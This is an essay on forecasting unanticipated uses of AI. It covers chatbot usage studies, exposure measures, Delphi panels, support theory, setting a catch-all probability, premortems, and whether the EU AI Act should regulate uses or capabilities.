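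| Group of categories | Share of messages, mid-2024 | Share of messages, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | about 5% |
| Pictures and other media | 2% | about 7% |

Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 to 73 per cent of the total in a year. Most of this change came from existing users rather than new kinds of people joining. Each group of users also sent more messages over time, which the researchers attribute partly to better models and partly to people "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities".

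Economists had mostly studied how language models would affect jobs. The task-scoring studies could not have predicted this personal use because they began from a list of paid tasks. The 2016 AI100 panel looked beyond paid work and named education, and about a tenth of ChatGPT messages were later requests for tutoring or teaching. But the panel's section on the home was about robots, and people have since used AI at home by asking chatbots about recipes, exercise and what to say to a relative.

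The sample left out business accounts, people under 18 and, most importantly here, programmers who reach OpenAI's models through other software. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of messages in the sample, whereas it made up a third of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude in an earlier study. A forecaster who looked only at ChatGPT would have badly underestimated how much people use AI for programming.

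Three studies show how much findings about chatbot use depend on whose conversations researchers collect. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories that people in four countries were paid to share. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) uses records from Microsoft's free chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access.

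| Study | Conversations | Users | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 | 1,252 online gig workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | 55–64% personal; work and coursework about a fifth each |
| Daepp and Slaughter | 686,722 | 54,841 repeat users in 227 countries and territories | Schooling the main use in two thirds of countries, especially poorer ones |
| Ma and colleagues | 37,845 | Australians using a free research service | Most conversations related to work |

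Ma and colleagues counted academic activity as work, while the four-country study counted coursework separately, so the Australian result may not be a contradiction. People who seek out a free research service may also differ from ordinary ChatGPT users.

Besides applying OpenAI's 24 categories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had software group similar conversations without preset categories, and named the groups afterwards. This method is especially useful for finding overlooked uses. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2 per cent. Current affairs came second in Nigeria, and self-reflection was among the top five in Brazil. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan, although none of the 24 categories is about religion. Ways to earn money online made up nearly 6 per cent in India and Pakistan, but the researchers had recruited everyone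 through a website for paid online work, so this figure is probably a poor guide to how common the use is among other people.

Emotional use is the hardest to measure. One widely read ranking in 2025, based on posts from Reddit, Quora and elsewhere, put therapy and companionship first. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 per cent of messages. People may post about the conversations that moved them and not about the emails they had corrected. The low figure also depends on how messages are categorised. One of the four-country researchers read 400 conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves and found that nearly all also contained a request, such as what a newly prescribed medicine does. A classifier that must choose one topic could file such a conversation under health.

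### Observed exposure

In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called *observed exposure*, which combines usage records with the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues. A task counts if it scored as exposed in that study and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight when the model does the task by itself and half weight when it helps a person. In simplified form,

observed exposure = share of working time on automated tasks + ½ × share on assisted tasks

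If a worker spends a quarter of the week on tasks that Claude automates and another quarter on tasks it assists with, the job's observed exposure is 37.5 per cent.

In computing and mathematical jobs, the older scores suggested that language models could speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but observed exposure was only 33 per cent. Forecasters can look in gaps like this for uses to investigate. One example is authorising repeat prescriptions, which a model could plausibly help with but which Anthropic had not seen Claude do. The obstacle could be the law, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. A forecaster who knows what the obstacle is can watch for its removal.

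The measure is meant to track effects on jobs, so it is poorly suited to finding unexpected uses. It starts from existing tasks in existing occupations and ignores personal use. It also leaves out tasks that the earlier raters thought a language model could not speed up, although these made up 3 per cent of the Claude usage that Anthropic had matched to tasks. Some of that 3 per cent is surely misclassified, but a forecaster should examine it first because it may include uses that experts thought impossible.

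### Crimes, complaints and off-label use

Criminals are often early users, because they gain a lot from a new method and don't wait for a finished product. In 2019 fraudsters cloned an executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. In 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornography with celebrities' faces swapped in. The 2016 panel's list of domains didn't include faked voices and pictures, but by 2019 a reader of crime reports could have added them. Databases of AI incidents now collect such cases, mostly from the news.

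Complaints to regulators show what people were trying to do when a product failed them. *WIRED* reported in 2025 that the US Federal Trade Commission had received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT. Many were about ordinary issues like subscriptions, but several described delusions or spiritual crises after long conversations. These complaints show that people were confiding in a chatbot for weeks at a time, which is hard to see in a table of message topics.

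Doctors' off-label prescriptions revealed many of the unforeseen drug uses, and other industries have similar records. A manufacturer can look for warranty claims on products that customers modified, and a software company can look for accounts whose activity does not match the product's purpose. All these records over-represent uses that cause trouble, and none gives the total number of users, so they can show that a use exists but not how common it is.

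### Delphi surveys and horizon scanning

Forecasters can also ask a panel what its members have noticed. The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does this through anonymous surveys. The organisers collect answers, send everyone a summary, ask people with unusual answers to explain them, then repeat the questions. Anonymity keeps junior members from deferring to senior ones.

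Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight studies. Most of the experiments tested students on questions whose answers were already known or soon would be, so the results are fair evidence that the method improves estimates but little evidence that it finds overlooked uses.

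The method may even work against unusual answers, since people tend to move towards the middle of the group when they see the summary. The opening question also affects the answers. RAND's 1964 Delphi survey, which supplied nearly all the expert forecasts that did badly in Mullins's comparison, asked one panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. People naturally answer such a question with inventions that address the problems of their own day.

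*Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of change, often in sources that specialists in the subject do not read. A group of conservation scientists led by William Sutherland at Cambridge has published a scan every year since 2009. Members ask their colleagues for little-known developments, score them privately, discuss them and score them again. The group then publishes fifteen. When it reviewed its first list ten years later, microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors had developed the most. This is encouraging evidence that the scan can pick topics that go on to develop, but it does not show how many important developments the scan missed.

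The choice of panel can matter more than its size. Suppose one person in 200 already uses a technology in some unexpected way. The chance that a random panel of 20 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the organisers instead choose only 12 people, but from a community where one in ten does it, the chance of including at least one who does rises to about 72 per cent. The organisers need to guess which communities are experimenting, but they don't need to know the use in advance. A panel for AI in 2020 might have included game designers, translators, fraud investigators and teenagers, as well as professors of computer science.

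### Language models as idea generators

A language model is trained on text about more industries than any panel has read about, so it seems well suited to finding overlooked uses. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), market researchers judged how well models could identify the needs behind customers' comments. Models with extra training for the task did at least as well as professional analysts, and much better than models without it. This makes it practical to search millions of complaints and forum posts for unmet needs. But the needs were already in the text, so the result does not show that a model can identify a use nobody has mentioned.

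Tests of open-ended invention are less encouraging. In 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT, and found that the ideas of those who used it were more alike. When asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The same year, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out research ideas from either a model or a human expert. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas highly before they were carried out, but once reviewers saw the results, ratings fell further for the model's ideas than for the experts'. Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer models may propose better ideas, but a forecaster should still check whether repeated requests produce different ones.

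We can't easily use old technologies to test whether a language model can find overlooked uses, because its training data includes what happened. A model asked for overlooked uses of the ARPANET will suggest email. Researchers have begun to train small models only on texts from before a chosen year. These models would make a fair test possible, but they are much weaker than current ones. Until somebody runs such a test, the safest way to use a model is to have people write their own list first and then have the model add to it, so that its familiar suggestions don't influence theirs.

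### Telling a growing use from a curiosity

These searches turn up far more small uses than anyone can follow. If a use has a share *s* today and doubles every *d* months, then

share after *t* months = *s* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

A use with a 0.5 per cent share that doubles every six months reaches 10 per cent in about 26 months. Repeated doubling eventually gives a share above 100 per cent, so for longer periods it is better to double the odds, which are the use's share divided by the combined share of all other uses.

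| Months from now | Doubling the share | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 2% |
| 24 | 8% | 7% |
| 36 | 32% | 24% |
| 48 | 128% (impossible) | 56% |

A forecaster can use a short routine to check whether the doubling is real. Its thresholds are rules of thumb, and someone with better data can tighten them.

1. **Use a big enough sample.** In 10,000 conversations, a 0.5 per cent use appears about 50 times, and chance moves that number by about 14 either way. A rise to 100 is then convincing. In 1,000 conversations, a rise from 5 to 10 could easily be luck.
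2. **Read 50 of the matches.** *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) found that even the best models it tested misclassified roughly one case in ten, and small errors can swamp a rare use. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of the real cases but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It would report a 0.5 per cent use as about 1.4 per cent, and when the use doubled, the reported share would rise by only about 30 per cent.
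3. **Measure three times, six months apart, and look for a doubling each time.** A simple rise is not enough. Three random numbers fall in rising order one time in six, so among 200 uses with no trend, about 33 would appear to be growing.
4. **Count people as well as messages.** Drop the use for now if a handful of people account for most of it, or if fewer than a third of those who try it are still doing it three months later.
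5. **Find it in a second place,** such as another company's product, a forum or web searches.

A use that passes all five tests deserves its own entry in a forecast. One that fails only the third should be checked again in six months, because some uses grow in jumps. Pictures and other media rose from 2 to about 7 per cent of ChatGPT messages in a year, doubling every 6.6 months on average. But Chatterji and colleagues found that the share spiked in April 2025, when OpenAI released new image features, then settled well above its old level. The use was real, but it may not double again until another release.

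A falling share can also hide a growing use. Technical help fell from 12 to about 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so requests for technical help roughly doubled.

### Uses that no record contains

Usage records describe the present, so a forecaster who relies on them may repeat the mistake they were meant to correct. The categories used to sort the records add to this risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that a classification built for a global product is better at capturing the uses its designers expected than other uses. Having software group the conversations before anyone assigns categories reduces this problem, as does reading whatever ends up under "other".

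If a technology is still too poor or too expensive for people to have started using it for something, that use won't appear in usage records, however they are categorized. In 2016, for example, no usage record anywhere would have shown someone proving new theorems with a language model. Daepp and Slaughter found a milder case in 2024. People in many Asian and African countries used English with the chatbot far more than their countries' languages would suggest, especially where models handled the local languages badly. Inferring low demand for those languages from their low use would therefore have been a mistake.

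Studying lead users partly answers the objection about cost, because some of them will pay today's price while most people wait for it to fall. If a job is worth $2,000 to one laboratory and $40 to everyone else, forecasters can observe the laboratory's use years before the others begin. But if the job is worth $40 to everybody, there is no early use to observe until the price falls that far, however many people want it.

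Failed requests help forecasters find uses that need a better system. People often ask chatbots for things the chatbots do badly, and a company that keeps those requests can see demand that its successful conversations don't show. Outsiders rarely see the requests, though they can find some of them in complaints and forum posts. Even the company sees only what people thought was worth asking. For example, few people in 2016 would have thought to ask a predictive keyboard for a mathematical proof.

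## How to plan for uses that nobody has listed

A forecaster who reasons from a technology's capabilities and watches its early users will still miss any use that nobody has thought of and nobody can yet afford.

Some uses also depend on a chain of earlier ones. *Economics for a creative world* (Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014) describes how the success of mainframe computers, together with the chip, made the personal computer possible. Wide sales of personal computers made word processing possible, and further steps led to the web and to selling on it. No step made the next one inevitable, so a forecaster in 1960 would have had to guess every step to predict online shopping.

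Two separate searches do give a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for lists of uses:

estimated total = uses on list A × uses on list B ÷ uses on both lists

Suppose one team lists 20 uses by reasoning from the capability, another lists 15 by watching early users, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The lists contain 25 different uses between them, so about five are missing. The real number is probably higher, because teams that read the same papers will produce lists that overlap more than independent ones would, and the formula leaves out uses that neither search could find.

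### The uses of a screwdriver

Some scholars think that no list of uses can be complete. The biologist Stuart Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks whether anyone can name all the uses of a screwdriver. People can turn screws with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick to spear fish, and they can rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Kauffman argues that the number of uses is indefinite, so the list is never finished. He also argues that the uses have no natural order, unlike whole numbers, which a computer can work through one by one. He concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, search for a new one.

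*Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (Felin, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014) applies this to business and argues that new products create new possibilities, much as new organs do in evolution. Some fish evolved a swim bladder from lungs that had partly filled with water, and once it existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside it. Economists often leave this out when they picture entrepreneurs as searching a landscape for its highest peaks, because that picture assumes every peak already exists. Felin and colleagues also conclude that a forecaster without a list of the possible uses can't give each one a probability in the way that we give a die a one-in-six chance of showing a four, because that requires knowing all six faces.

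The argument is convincing that a complete list of uses is possible in principle, but weaker on how to search it. A computer could print every string of English words, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and would eventually print a description of every use that anyone could describe. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, nearly all of them nonsense, and nobody could pick the uses out of them.

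People can find some uses of a technology even if they can't find all of them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Felin and Singell note in *Technology* that the number of possible combinations of technologies is astronomically large. They ask how people nevertheless arrive at useful ones, which presupposes that people do.

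Kauffman and his co-authors concede two points that matter to forecasters. Felin and colleagues accept that people can list all the options in some narrow settings. Koppl and colleagues write that probabilities can't generally be defined unless people describe the possible events "only in very general terms". "At least one important use will come from outside this list" is a very general description, and a forecaster can estimate its probability from how often earlier lists left out an important use.

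Forecasters can also rule things out. In his reply to Rosenberg, Joel Mokyr notes that biologists can't predict which species will evolve but can safely rule out a 300-pound insect, because it would not survive. The screwdriver argument therefore works only against complete forecasts, including any whose named uses add up to 100 per cent. A forecaster can still list some uses and leave an honest share for the rest.

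### What people do with an incomplete list

People are bad at estimating by instinct how much belongs in a catch-all category. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a version with three branches missing. They would have assigned the full share of those branches to "all other problems" if they had noticed what was gone, but they did not.

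*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results. The last column shows the total share that people with the full diagram gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems".

| Who | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
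| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities, but the warning did not help much. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as everyone else. By their own figures, the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same diagram. But only 29 mechanics took part, including the 13 who saw the full version, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

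Nobody measured why cars really fail to start, so the experiment shows only that people were inconsistent with one another. The faults were also ones most drivers have heard of, such as ignition trouble. Forecasters may do worse, because they have to think of uses nobody has heard of yet, such as online shopping in 1960.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). The credibility explanation is a concern for forecasts by distinguished panels, because readers may trust the panel to have listed every important use.

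The abstract of *Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A forecast that divides transport into cars, trucks and drones may therefore make transport seem too important before anyone has considered the evidence.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, rather than of the event it refers to. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it:

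judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

A detailed description generally attracts more support than a vague one, even when both cover the same possibilities. Suppose a forecaster's named uses have a combined support of 60 and the phrase "other uses" has 10. "Other uses" then has 14 per cent of the total support (10 ÷ 70). If the forecaster replaces that phrase with four kinds of unlisted use, each with a support of 8, together they have 35 per cent (32 ÷ 92), even though the technology hasn't changed.

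Doctors do the same with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them judged the probability of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. The others saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The longer list also lowered the probability doctors gave to gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 31 to 16 per cent.

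The wording can affect decisions too. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis, 20 per cent ordered a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it also mentioned four other possible causes. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities that are equally specific.

But splitting a category into parts can also make its total probability too high. When 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each judged one of four possible outcomes for the same heart patient, the average probabilities added up to 164 per cent. So a forecaster needs evidence from outside the list to decide how much probability to give the catch-all.

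### Setting a catch-all

Suppose a panel in 2026 is forecasting what robots that can learn most simple physical jobs will mainly be used for in 2036. It has named twelve uses and given them a total of 85 points out of 100, which leaves 15 for all other uses.

The coverage of earlier forecasts is a better starting point for estimating how much a panel will miss than the panel's instinct. The 2016 AI100 report missed between 55 and 73 per cent of the fields that mattered ten years later. The report and Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast together missed 36 per cent. A panel that has searched in both ways might reasonably expect to miss about half. This figure is rough because all these scores come from one technology and one list of eleven fields.

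Coverage counts uses, whereas the panel's points measure importance, so the panel has to convert one into the other:

catch-all = *m* × *r* ÷ (*m* × *r* + 1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the share of important uses that the panel expects to miss, and *r* is the average importance of a missed use relative to a named one. If *m* is one half, the catch-all gets 33 per cent when missed uses are half as important as named ones, 50 per cent when they are equally important, and 67 per cent when they are twice as important. Named uses have a head start, which is a reason to choose a low *r*, but nearly all the most important later uses of drugs were far from the original purpose, which is a reason to choose a high one. The panel settles on 40 points, which treats a missed use as about two thirds as important as a named one.

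We can check the figure of 40 against the fault-tree results. People who saw shortened diagrams gave "all other problems" between 30 and 49 per cent of the share it should have had. If the panel's 15 points are too low by the same proportion, the right figure is between about 31 and 50, and 40 is near the middle of that range.

The panel then multiplies each named use's points by 60/85, so a use with 34 points falls to 24. Finally, the panel splits the catch-all into kinds of use, as Redelmeier and colleagues advise, but keeps its total at 40.

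| Kind of unlisted use | Points | How to learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs worth doing only when robots cost a tenth as much | 10 | Extend the cost curve and search again |
| Jobs that need an invention nobody has made yet | 8 | Ask engineers what is holding them back |
| Jobs in trades that nobody on the panel knows | 8 | Show people in those trades a working robot |
| Company, play and showing off | 5 | Watch what owners do in their spare time |
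| Crime and war | 4 | Talk to police, insurers and soldiers |
| Anything else | 5 | Keep some time and money in reserve |

The split is guesswork, but it gives the panel something to investigate, which a single line marked "other" would not. The last row has to stay because the list of kinds may be incomplete too.

### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the *premortem* to help teams find fault with a plan they have just made. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed completely. People spend a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading them aloud until none are left. The team then strengthens the plan.

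The robot panel could use this prompt: "It is 2036. Robots are everywhere, and their most important use is missing from our list. What is it, and why did we leave it out?" The reasons people give may be more useful than the uses they name. If several people write that the use seemed undignified, or that nobody on the panel would ever need it, the panel has found a kind of use it tends to ignore.

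The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which examined the kinds of explanation people gave but not whether they were correct. The study also found that placing the event in the past made little difference. People gave longer explanations when they treated the outcome as certain, so the leader of a premortem should say that the forecast has failed rather than that it might fail.

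In 2010 Klein and two colleagues asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of criticism did, such as listing its pros and cons. This would help a panel that thinks 15 points is plenty. But neither study tested whether a premortem identifies problems that later occur, or uses that later matter. Support theory also suggests that a use will seem more likely when somebody has just described it vividly, so a panel should collect ideas in one session and assign points in another.

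### How far to move from the present

A forecaster also has to decide how much the rest of the forecast should differ from today. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for keeping it similar in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

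*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a 2026 essay from their newsletter, applies this argument to programming. It divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result, and holds that AI mainly speeds up the writing. The essay cites research in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, depending on the study. If a share *c* of the work became instant and the rest stayed the same,

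overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

Instant coding would make a developer only 1.1 times as fast at the lower figure and about 2.6 times as fast at the higher one.

The essay also offers evidence about layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This is weak evidence because companies fill in the form themselves. A stronger study, by Federal Reserve economists, found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for five years, employment would be about 14 per cent lower than otherwise, a large effect even without mass layoffs.

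All this concerns jobs, which are a social effect. Programming as an application of AI changed within a few years, and adoption was exceptionally rapid, according to the essay. In the cases examined so far, including Steinhardt's and Daniel Kokotajlo's, forecasts of AI's capabilities have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. A forecaster would therefore do well to predict less change in employment and institutions than in capabilities and uses.

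The right distance also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If important new uses appear at a steady rate, and a list made today will cover a share *k* of the important uses in ten years, then

share missed after *t* years = 1 − *k*^(*t*/10)

The table uses the 2016 AI100 report's two scores for *k*.

| Years ahead | Missed, if *k* is 45% (generous score) | Missed, if *k* is 27% (strict score) |
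|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 23% |
| 5 | 33% | 48% |
| 10 | 55% | 73% |
| 20 | 79% | 93% |

New uses often appear in bursts, as they did after ChatGPT, so these are averages at best. But they suggest that a company planning its next two years can mostly rely on current uses, while a school planning for the careers of today's pupils can't.

### Decisions that are easy to reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet see what needs changing. By the time they can see, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, chemists introduced CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous coolants. In 1974 other chemists realised that CFCs could destroy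 the ozone layer, but by then factories and households all over the world relied on them.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose errors they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

Rosenberg similarly thinks that committing early to one large research project is usually wasteful, and that governments should fund a varied set of projects and decide in stages. He criticizes American energy officials after the war for concentrating so much on nuclear power that they neglected the alternatives, including more efficient use of energy. He wants government to "open many windows" and let private companies explore what they see through them. He also values markets for ending failed projects "quickly and unsentimentally", which he implies government laboratories do less well.

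Small trials can save a lot of money. Suppose there are ten ways to build something, only one works, and nobody knows which. Fully developing any one of them costs $100 million, while a trial that shows whether it works costs $5 million. Fully developing one after another until one works costs $550 million on average. Trying all ten first and then developing the right one costs $150 million.

The advantage shrinks if small trials give misleading results. A trial with a hundred users might have shown that people liked social media, but not what it would do to an election. Some systems, such as railway networks, are of little use until they are large. Rosenberg also does not compare his examples with large commitments that succeeded. His advice is most useful where a trial is cheap and a mistake would be hard to undo. Before building a new department, a college unsure which jobs robots will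 do could offer short courses that it can replace every year.

### Rules for uses and rules for capabilities

Legislators face Collingridge's dilemma too, and the European Union's AI Act shows how a use they did not list can catch them unprepared. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by what their makers intended them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed certain uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing, as high-risk and imposed strict duties for them. Makers of most other systems had few or no duties apart from ensuring that people knew when they were talking to a machine.

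A model that can help a pupil revise, screen job applicants and draft a court judgment has no single intended use. EU governments noticed this problem before ChatGPT appeared, but their first draft on the subject, in November 2021, mostly said that such general-purpose systems would not fall under the AI Act by default. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament pressed for binding duties, and the final 2024 law includes them. Companies that make general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk" under the law, its maker must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

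France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties in late 2023, arguing that the risks lie in how people use AI. Their argument has considerable merit. A model that is harmless when people use it to find recipes can do serious harm when a lender uses it to decide who gets a loan. Regulators of medicine or banking already know what goes wrong in their fields, and a rule against unfair hiring stays relevant whatever technology an employer uses.

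The weakness of regulating uses is that legislators have to forecast them. The Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses, but only within the eight areas it lists, so adding a use outside them would require new legislation.

Rules based on a model's capabilities can cover uses that nobody has listed. They also place the duty on the company best able to fulfil it, because a hospital that buys a chatbot can't inspect or repair the underlying model. Some capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, are dangerous whatever the maker intended.

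But regulators need a way to measure capability, and the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ calculations to train would take about 4 × 10²³ after three years. It would fall far below the threshold but be just as capable. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model, but it has to notice the problem first.

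The EU has both kinds of rule. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, will apply last. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is weak evidence about which approach is better, since the Commission proposed it largely because technical standards were not ready.

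The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. The 2021 proposal had required people to label faked pictures but had not banned this use. Legislators needed five years and a new law to add it to the list.

### Review dates and triggers

The AI Act requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. Forecasters can also schedule regular reviews, and the right interval depends on how fast uses can grow. A use that doubles every six months grows fourfold in one year and sixteenfold in two, by which time changing course may be difficult.

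Some events should prompt a review before the next date. A panel should write these triggers down in advance, with a number where possible and the name of the person who will watch for each. Otherwise its members may explain away the first signs that they were wrong. The robot panel might choose these:

| Trigger | What the panel does |
|---|---|
| The price of a capable robot halves | Searches again from the capability |
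| Engineers remove an obstacle, such as unreliable hands | Reconsiders every use that the obstacle had ruled out |
| An unlisted use passes 2 per cent of recorded use in two surveys running | Gives it an entry of its own |
| Insurers or police report three similar incidents involving an unlisted use | Investigates within a month |
| Two reviews pass and no use has left the catch-all | Checks whether anyone has been looking |

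When a use gets its own entry, the panel should estimate the catch-all again instead of just subtracting that use's points from it, because the new list is incomplete too. By the second or third review, the panel can use better evidence than the AI100 report, because it can count how many of the uses that have since become important were on its own first list.
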